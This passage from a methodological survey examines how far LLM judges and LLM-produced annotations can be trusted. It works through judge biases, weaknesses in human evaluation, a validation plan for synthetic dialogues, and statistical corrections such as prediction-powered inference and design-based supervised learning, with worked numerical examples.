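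In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2025) compared model judges' assessments with people's, using conversations between simulated users and chatbots. One model wrote the user's messages, and another rejected those that seemed unnatural. GPT-4.1 then checked the chatbots' replies for problems, and the researchers used its findings to choose 100 conversations in each of six languages for people to assess.

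Six models, including GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3, rated the same conversations. Their ratings correlated with people's overall ratings at between 0.27 and 0.45. In one conversation, a user asked for data on global religious trends, and the chatbot asked whether she had seen any herself. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the chatbot 5 out of 5 and praised it for addressing her questions. A person gave it 3.5 because it had not answered.

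Even the best models had F-scores below 0.4 for finding failures of empathy, common sense or relevance, and two human annotators agreed with each other considerably better. The models were good at recognising conversations without a given problem, but that is easy when the problem is rare. If 10 conversations in 100 lack empathy, a judge that never detects this is still right 90% of the time.

The selection of conversations may have made the models look better than they were. Mendonça and colleagues acknowledge that their sample overrepresents the problems that GPT-4.1 could find. If GPT-4.1 overlooked a certain kind of problem, few conversations with that problem would have reached the human annotators.

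The human ratings were also an uncertain standard. In the four languages with two annotators, Krippendorff's alpha for overall quality was between 0.26 and 0.47. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) see this as a general weakness in the case for model judges. Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human scores, which may themselves be poor measurements.

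Their main example is SummEval, a collection of human ratings of news summaries. Its annotators compared several summaries at once on a five-point scale and received a definition of fluency. Later researchers tested model judges against those ratings but used different scales, different ways of comparing summaries and, in one case, no definition of fluency. A correlation obtained this way does not show that the people and the model were judging the same thing.

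Chehbouni and colleagues also review evidence that judges give higher scores to longer answers and to text from their own family of models. A related bias, called preference leakage, arises when the model that generated the training data is closely related to the judge. The trained system learns traits that the judge scores highly, so its score rises even if people see no improvement.

### Where models and people agree

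A model judge does not always miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the dialogue. On the ambulance dialogues, the two models and the professional gave EMSDialog almost the same score for naturalness, and they ranked five of the six generation methods in the same order. The exception was NoteChat, whose utterances averaged 18 tokens, compared with six in real ambulance conversations. The models may have penalized long utterances less than someone who has worked in an ambulance would. The professional read only one dialogue for each of 43 conditions, whereas the models scored the whole collection.

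Agreement between models and people also depends on what they are rating. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5's ratings with those of human annotators on 50 samples from everyday conversations. The correlations were above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information, but only about 0.35 for style and intention. The researchers therefore used only meaning and completeness as rewards to train their own model.

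Newer models can recognise AI text better than people can. In the test by Hager and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the human chat partner 78% of the time, far more often than people had. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 59% when the AI system played a character, and developers of synthetic dialogues nearly always ask models to play one. Claude Opus 4.6 was also newer than the systems it judged and may have been trained on their output.

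Bavaresco (2025) recommends checking a model judge against human annotations for each task before relying on it. *The Progress Illusion* (2025) reports that some judges rank systems well only within certain ranges of ability, so a high correlation across all dialogues may not be enough. For example, a judge that easily separates terrible dialogues from decent ones may be useless for choosing between two good collections.

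### Weaknesses in human evaluation

Replacing the model with people helps only if the human evaluation is sound, and published papers often report too little for readers to judge that. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent language-processing conference papers that used people to evaluate longer generated texts. They checked whether each paper reported 20 details, such as who the annotators were and what instructions they received. The median paper reported seven, and none reported all 20.

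| Detail | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Number of texts evaluated | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Instructions to annotators | about 50% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| Steps to ensure the quality of annotations | 22% |
| Statistical measures such as confidence | 9% |
| Calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

Researchers may have taken steps they did not report, so these figures do not show how often they worked carelessly. However, Mei and colleagues gave credit for even a brief mention of a detail. Studies most often used three annotators, with little justification, and some researchers did the annotation themselves. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that even datasets known for having several ratings per item had too few for reliable tests.

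Reporting agreement is not enough either. In the cyberbullying study, the experts' agreement on realism was −0.03 by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among several raters, but 0.86 by PABAK, an alternative that assumes chance would spread ratings evenly over the scale. Nearly all ratings were 4 or 5. Kazemi and colleagues reasonably prefer PABAK for showing that the experts gave similar scores. But the kappa near zero means that when one expert rated an excerpt as less realistic than other excerpts, the other experts generally did not, so the ratings are weak evidence about which conversations were better.

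### A check for 1,000 dialogues

Suppose a hospital has generated 1,000 synthetic calls to its telephone advice line to teach new nurses and to train a program that flags urgent calls. Teaching requires realistic conversations, so testing how well the program performs after training on the calls is not enough.

1. **Collect real calls.** The team obtains 500 real calls from the same advice line, with permission, and keeps them away from whoever writes the prompts. Transcribers keep the fillers, interruptions and small talk. The team sets aside 200 calls for testing the program.
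2. **Draw a random sample.** The team picks 300 synthetic calls by lot and pairs each with a real call about a similar complaint. All transcripts get the same layout, with no names or dates that reveal their source.
3. **Have experts rate calls.** Three experienced nurses who did not help generate the calls each rate the same 60 real and 60 synthetic ones, in random order. They score the caller and the nurse separately from 1 to 5, with a written example for each score.
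4. **Run a guessing test.** Six other people, some nurses and some former callers, each judge 150 pairs over several short sessions, so that three people see every pair. Each also gets ten pairs with a deliberately crude synthetic call, to show whether they are paying attention.
5. **Compare statistics.** A program compares all 1,000 synthetic calls with the 300 real ones on a few features chosen in advance, such as length, interruptions and how worry rises and falls. It also compares two random halves of the real calls, to show how much real calls differ by chance.
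6. **Train and test the program.** The team trains it with and without the synthetic calls and tests both versions on the 200 real calls set aside.

The team writes down what counts as failure before anyone sees a result. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (2025) shows why. The researchers found highly significant differences between real and synthetic therapy sessions in utterance length and vocabulary richness, then concluded that these did not compromise the dialogues' integrity. They may be right, but without a limit set in advance, it is unclear what result would have made them reject the dialogues.

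| Check | The synthetic calls fail if |
|---|---|
| Ratings | the results cannot rule out that they score more than 0.5 points below real calls |
| Guessing | the results cannot rule out that people are right more than 60% or less than 40% of the time |
| Statistics | any chosen feature differs by more than its limit |
| Training | the program finds no more urgent calls with them than without them, or raises more false alarms than the hospital can handle |

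The limits are judgements, and another team might choose stricter ones. An accuracy of 60% in the guessing test means people recognise one synthetic call in five and guess on the rest. With 300 pairs, the calls pass if people are right between 45% and 55% of the time. To be cautious, this calculation counts each pair once, although three people judge it. Calls that nobody could tell from real ones would pass about 93% of the time. With only 100 pairs, they would pass about 24% of the time, because chance would usually push the result too far from 50%.

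The report should give raw agreement and alpha for the ratings, separately for real and synthetic calls, along with each person's accuracy in the guessing test. If five people guess at random and the sixth is right 90% of the time, average accuracy will be only about 57%, but the sixth has found a real difference and can probably explain it.

After the nurses have scored the 120 calls, the team can have a language model score them too, choosing one unrelated to the model that wrote the synthetic calls. If it finds a gap between real and synthetic calls similar to the one the nurses found, the team can use it to look for weak calls among the rest. If it scores the two groups alike, as DeepSeek-V2 did, its approval of the other calls is weak evidence that they are good.

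A sample cannot show that every call is safe. If eight of the 1,000 calls contained dangerous advice, a random 300 would miss all eight about 6% of the time (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). A nurse therefore has to read every call that will be used for teaching. If the calls fail the check and the team rewrites its prompts, it should repeat the check with new synthetic calls and, where possible, new real ones. Otherwise it may fix only the faults that the first raters noticed.

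## Wrong research conclusions and how human labels correct them

Researchers label thousands of letters to find out whether anger is rising, or whether one newspaper's readers are angrier than another's, and seldom need to know whether a particular letter is angry. A model's labels can lead to the wrong answer about trends or differences between groups even if most of the labels are correct, as with sarcasm in the two forums described earlier.

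### When errors differ between groups

Suppose 30% of the letters to each of two newspapers, A and B, are angry. Readers of A write bluntly, and the model recognises 95% of their angry letters. Readers of B are icily polite, and the model recognises only 75% of theirs. It never labels a calm letter angry.

| | Newspaper A | Newspaper B |
|---|---|---|
| Letters that are angry | 30% | 30% |
| Letters the model labels angry | 28.5% | 22.5% |
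| Labels that are correct | 98.5% | 92.5% |

With equal numbers of letters from each newspaper, 95.5% of the labels are correct, but they show a false difference of six percentage points between newspapers. This happens because the errors are correlated with the variable under study, the newspaper.

More data makes this worse. With 100 letters from each newspaper, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 18 points, so a careful researcher would draw no conclusion. With 10,000 from each, the interval narrows to between 4.8 and 7.2 points, and she would confidently report a false difference.

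A less accurate model that missed 25% of the angry letters to each newspaper would correctly show no difference. But uniform errors can still distort a real difference. If 40% of letters to A and 20% of letters to B were angry, that model would label 30% and 15% as angry, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 15.

Fang and colleagues show similar effects in a simulation that relates students' performance to how specific their goals are. With correct scores, the estimated slope was 0.49. Adding one point to every specificity score left the slope unchanged, while random errors reduced it to 0.29.

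In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records to test whether a new antibiotic causes more side effects than an older drug. The true effect was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly missed side effects of the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly missed side effects of the older drug | 93.8% | 1.43 |

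The least accurate annotator came closest to the truth, but only slightly closer than the last one. The annotator that missed side effects of the new drug made it look much safer than it was.

Real models can be consistently biased in this way. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that three models were biased towards neutral labels when classifying the stance of 280 tweets on abortion, with all four prompting methods tested. If one side of the debate tends to express its views less directly, such a bias could make that side look smaller than it is.

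### Testing 2,361 hypotheses

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead to different conclusions from human labels. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels across 37 social science tasks. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

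The researchers tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted three kinds of wrong conclusion: a significant difference where the human labels showed none, no significant difference where the human labels showed one, and a significant difference in the opposite direction.

| Source of labels | Overall risk | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference |
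|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three figures. It gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels, so it can differ from the share of the 2,361 hypotheses that led to a wrong conclusion.

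Random labels seldom produced false differences between groups, because they were unrelated to which group a text belonged to. Labels from the models produced false differences about three times as often, which suggests that many of the models' errors differed between groups. Even when a model found a real difference in the right direction, it misjudged the size by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

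Some of these wrong conclusions are minor. If human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and model labels give 0.04, this counts as a false difference in the study, although the two estimates may be almost the same. Error rates approached 70% when p-values were close to the 0.05 threshold but remained substantial far from it, so borderline results explain only part of the risk.

The risk of a wrong conclusion was as low as 5% for detecting humour and above 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology. Even highly accurate labels could lead to wrong conclusions. On one task about student essays, some labels had an F-score of 0.93 but led to wrong conclusions half the time.

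Baumann and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the risk and how well human annotators agreed, so a researcher can't assume that a task is safe for a model just because people find it easy. The result is weaker evidence that agreement never matters, because the researchers had removed texts on which annotators disagreed. Agreement was therefore perfect on most of the tasks where they could measure it, which left little variation to correlate with the risk.

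A dishonest researcher could also exploit the differences between models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. Registering the model and prompt before the analysis and reporting every combination tried make this manipulation harder.

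### Newer models and imperfect human labels

This study used Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o models, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models may carry less risk, but later studies are smaller and measure different things.

Yang and Wang reanalysed two published studies with eight openly available models. One was a trial of reading lessons with 5,494 young pupils, in which trained people had scored the pupils' essays. The estimated effect of the lessons was 0.44 with the human scores and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' scores. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B produced the scores that correlated best with the human ones, but it did not give the estimate closest to 0.44.

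The other study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. Crowd workers' labels showed that it does, by about 24 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B's labels supported this finding, while those of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B suggested the opposite. The task depends on implied meaning, since a report can credit officials without saying so directly. Annotators disagreed with each other on 29% to 66% of the news items.

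All these comparisons use human labels as the standard. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that they treated those labels as error-free, although many of their texts had only one annotator. If human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence, as Nakamura and colleagues argue, some of the conclusions counted as wrong may be correct.

This objection weakens the 31% figure as an estimate of how often researchers would be wrong about the world. The underlying problem remains, because two models that support opposite conclusions about the same news reports can't both be right. The figure may also be too low, because it excludes texts that divided annotators, which were probably the hardest for the models.

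### Correcting an estimate with 200 human labels

A researcher can correct a model's errors without finding every wrong label. She only needs to know their average effect on the estimate, which she can learn by having people label a random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method. For an average, the formula is

estimate = model's average over all texts + average of (human label − model label) over the audited sample.

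Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 texts positive. People then label 200 of them, chosen at random. In this sample, the model had labelled 32% positive and people label 25% positive, so the correction is −7 points:

30% + (25% − 32%) = 23%.

The result is lower than the 25% from human labels alone because the sample happened to contain slightly too many texts that the model labels positive. The model's labels for the other texts show this imbalance, and the formula adjusts for it.

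The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary between samples, and it depends on how often the model and people disagree. In this sample, 11% of texts were false positives, which the model labelled positive and people labelled negative, and 4% were false negatives, which the model labelled negative and people labelled positive.

1. The variance of the difference between the two labels is 0.11 + 0.04 − 0.07² ≈ 0.145. Dividing by 200 gives about 0.000726.
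2. The variance of the model's own labels is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.000021.
3. The square root of the sum is about 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points.

With the 200 human labels alone, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 200), or about 3.1 points. Adding the model's 10,000 labels therefore improves precision about as much as adding 50 more human labels would.

The gain is small because the correction is still estimated from the 200 audited texts, and the model and human labels disagree on 15% of them. Labeling a million more texts with the model would hardly help, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the audited sample. A more accurate model would help a great deal. If it disagreed with people on only 4% of texts, with equal numbers of errors in each direction, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, the same as from roughly 850 human labels alone.

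Using the model's labels without correction gives an estimate of 30% with a standard error of only 0.5 points. The standard error measures only chance variation, not the model's bias, so it makes the estimate look more reliable than it is.

*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently tested prediction-powered inference and found that it kept the false positive rate at the intended level. An earlier correction method did so only under very strong assumptions.

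### Giving the model's labels less weight

The original formula can do worse than human labels alone if the model is inaccurate. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adding a weight λ:

estimate = λ × (model's average over all texts) + average of (human label − λ × model label) over the audited sample.

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 leaves out the model's labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and that a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as an estimate from human labels alone. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) gives the best weight as the covariance between the human and model labels divided by the variance of the model's labels, limited to values between 0 and 1.

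In the example, people and the model agree on a positive label for 21% of the audited texts. The covariance is 0.21 − 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.13, and the variance of the model's labels in the sample is 0.32 × 0.68 ≈ 0.218, so the best weight is about 0.6. Using this weight changes the estimate to 23.8% and reduces the standard error from 2.7 points to 2.4. With the weighted method, 200 human labels give about as much precision as 340 human labels would alone.

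### Design-based supervised learning

Social scientists usually want to relate labels to another variable, such as the newspaper a letter was written to. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduced design-based supervised learning for this purpose. In one of the paper's simulations, model labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence interval from an uncorrected regression contained the true value only 40% of the time.

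Their method gives every text a corrected label:

corrected label = predicted label + (R ÷ π) × (human label − predicted label)

R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the researcher selects that text for human labelling. In the 10,000-text example, π is 0.02, so each text labelled by a person represents 50 texts. If the model labels a text positive and a person labels it negative, the corrected label is 1 + 50 × (0 − 1) = −49. This makes no sense as a label for one text, but the average of the corrected labels over all 10,000 texts is again 23%.

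The prediction can be the model's own label, but more often a second program, trained on the audited texts, predicts the human label from the model's label and other information, such as the source. The researcher then runs her regression on the corrected labels as if they were ordinary data, with standard errors that account for the sampling. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) explains that this method differs only slightly from prediction-powered inference for estimating an average.

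The same correction would remove the false difference between the newspapers. If people labelled 1,000 randomly chosen letters to each newspaper, they would find that the model had missed about 15 angry letters to A and about 75 to B. Adding 1.5 percentage points to the estimate for A and 7.5 to the estimate for B brings both to about 30%.

Every text must have a known, nonzero probability of being audited. The researcher can audit difficult texts more often, as long as the formula uses the correct probabilities. If she audits only the texts on which the model seems unsure, she learns nothing about the errors the model makes confidently.

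Fang and colleagues recommend free software for both methods: *ppi_py* for Python and *dsl* for R. The *dsl* package can also correct errors in an explanatory variable, such as when the model labels how specific each student's goals are and the researcher uses those labels to predict performance.

### Fewer false findings and more missed effects

Correction reduces false findings but makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose a researcher compares two groups of 10,000 texts and audits 200 in each, with error rates like those in the example. Without correction, a difference of 1.3 percentage points would be significant. With the original correction formula, the difference would have to be about 7.6 points to be significant, and she would miss a real difference of five points about three times in four.

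When Baumann and colleagues replaced some of the model's labels with human ones but made no statistical correction, they still found differences for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where none existed. Design-based supervised learning greatly reduced this rate. Confidence-driven inference, a related method that also has people label texts the model probably got wrong, brought it down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But correction also raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

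Using only the human labels worked surprisingly well. With 100 human labels, the rate of false differences was about 10%. With 1,000, the overall risk was about 20%, which was lower on average than for any method that used model labels.

This seems to conflict with the theory that a well-weighted correction is at least as precise as human labels alone, but that theory assumes large samples. With a small audit, the researcher also has to estimate the weight, or train the second program, from the same few labels. In some of the datasets, 1,000 human labels also covered as much as 70% of the texts, so the model's labels could add little.

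The better choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. A researcher who announces a new discovery should correct the labels or rely on human ones. For a first search through many possible effects, uncorrected labels may be acceptable if she tests anything she finds on human-labelled data.

### Keeping the model's probabilities

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, found a cheap way to make correction more precise. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each label instead of a single label. If a model gives "hate speech" a probability of 0.55 and a person disagrees, the correction for that text is −0.55 instead of −1. Smaller corrections make the estimate less variable, provided the probabilities help predict what people would choose.

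The researchers tested this on comments from social media, reports of protests and sentences from news articles. For the comments, they estimated how hate speech differed between Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The table shows the typical error of such estimates, in percentage points, compared with the results from all the human labels. Each range covers the three models. "Simple correction" follows prediction-powered inference with no weight, and "learned correction" follows design-based supervised learning.

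| Method | Hate speech, 300 texts labelled by people | Protests, 450 texts labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Model labels, no correction | 3.3 to 5.5 | 3.4 to 4.0 |
| Model labels, simple correction | 5.7 to 6.3 | 5.2 to 5.4 |
| Probabilities, simple correction | 4.8 to 5.8 | 4.4 to 4.5 |
| Model labels, learned correction | 4.8 to 4.9 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| Probabilities, learned correction | 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.1 to 4.3 |

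Across the three datasets, using probabilities instead of single labels reduced the error of the simple correction by 3% to 21% and of the learned correction by 1% to 4%. The learned correction gains less because the second program already makes up for some of the information lost in a single label. In this study, unlike in Baumann and colleagues' study, learned correction was always more accurate than human labels alone.

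The simple correction with single labels was slightly or clearly worse than human labels alone on these two datasets. The weight in *PPI++* is meant to solve this problem.

Uncorrected model labels did better than any correction on the protest data, and sometimes on the hate speech data. In these cases, the models' bias was smaller than the chance error from a few hundred human labels. This is encouraging, but not clear evidence that newer models have solved the problem. Qwen3-32B had the lowest uncorrected error on both datasets, but it led to wrong conclusions 35% of the time in the study by Baumann and colleagues. A researcher can't know that the bias is small until people have labelled a sample, and labelling more texts with the model won't reduce the bias.

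### Adaptive auditing

Human annotation is most useful for texts whose human label is hardest to predict from the model's output. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns which texts these are as the labels come in.

1. Several models judge each new text.
2. A program uses their output, and all the human labels so far, to estimate how uncertain the human label is.
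3. The program sends the text to a person with a probability proportional to that uncertainty, but never below a set minimum.
4. The estimate gives each human label more weight if its text had a lower chance of selection.

Suppose the program estimates a 50% chance that people would label one text positive and a 2% chance for another. The standard deviations of the labels are 0.50 and 0.14, so it would audit texts like the first about 3.6 times as often as texts like the second. The minimum audit rate matters because some estimates near 0% or 100% may be wrong, and occasional checks will reveal this.

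The method also lets a team stop collecting labels as soon as the estimate is precise enough. Gao and colleagues calculate a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. If a team checked an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every label and stopped when the result looked good, the interval would exclude the true value more than 5% of the time.

On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to ten percentage points, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. The competing method also chose texts adaptively, so the 21% saving is not relative to a simple random sample. The method estimates only averages, not regressions. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, which used regressions, how the researchers chose texts for people to label mattered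 little compared with how they used the labels.

### When the audit labels contain mistakes

All these corrections move the estimate towards the one human labels would give. If the people doing the audit overlook polite anger, as the model does, the corrected estimate will still be wrong.

Many teams have ordinary annotators label a sample and ask an expert to settle some cases. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the correction to this arrangement. The expert's decisions correct the annotators' labels, and the corrected labels then correct the model's. In tests on simulated data and on Wikipedia comments with partly simulated labels, typical errors were 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's decisions alone.

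The expert can concentrate on texts that divided the annotators but must also check a random share of those they agreed on. Otherwise, mistakes that the annotators share would go unnoticed. The method treats the expert's decision as correct, so it can't help if experts would reasonably disagree.

### Ambiguity-aware bounds

Some texts have no single correct label even after a team has improved its codebook. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range of results that covers every way of settling these texts. For the share of positive texts, the ends of the range are

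- lower bound = clearly positive texts ÷ all texts;
- upper bound = (clearly positive texts + ambiguous texts) ÷ all texts.

If 250 of 1,000 texts are clearly positive, 650 are clearly negative and 100 are ambiguous, the share of positive texts is between 25% and 35%, depending on how many of the ambiguous ones are counted as positive. Collecting more texts of the same kind would narrow a confidence interval but not this range, because the same share of them would be ambiguous.

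Reviewing every text for ambiguity would take too long, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement between models as a first estimate and correct it with a random sample that a careful reviewer checks. Suppose the models disagree on 14% of all texts. In the sample, they disagree on 15%, but the reviewer finds only 11% ambiguous. The corrected share is 14% + (11% − 15%) = 10%, which is the width of the range in the example. Prediction-powered inference uses the same calculation, but for the label instead of ambiguity.

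Nakamura and colleagues advise reviewers to count a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another reasonable label. Counting too many makes the range wider than necessary, but missing ambiguous texts can make it too narrow. The basic version assumes that the labels of clear texts are correct, so researchers still need to correct model errors separately.

The bounds can show whether a finding depends on how people read the ambiguous texts. If the share of positive texts is between 25% and 35% in one group and between 40% and 48% in another, it is higher in the second group however people read those texts. If the second range were 30% to 40%, the bounds alone would not establish a difference, because every ambiguous text could be positive in the first group and negative in the second, although that is unlikely if the texts are similar. A researcher with good reason to think the same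 reading applies in both groups could compare 25% with 30% and 35% with 40%, and would find a difference of five points either way.
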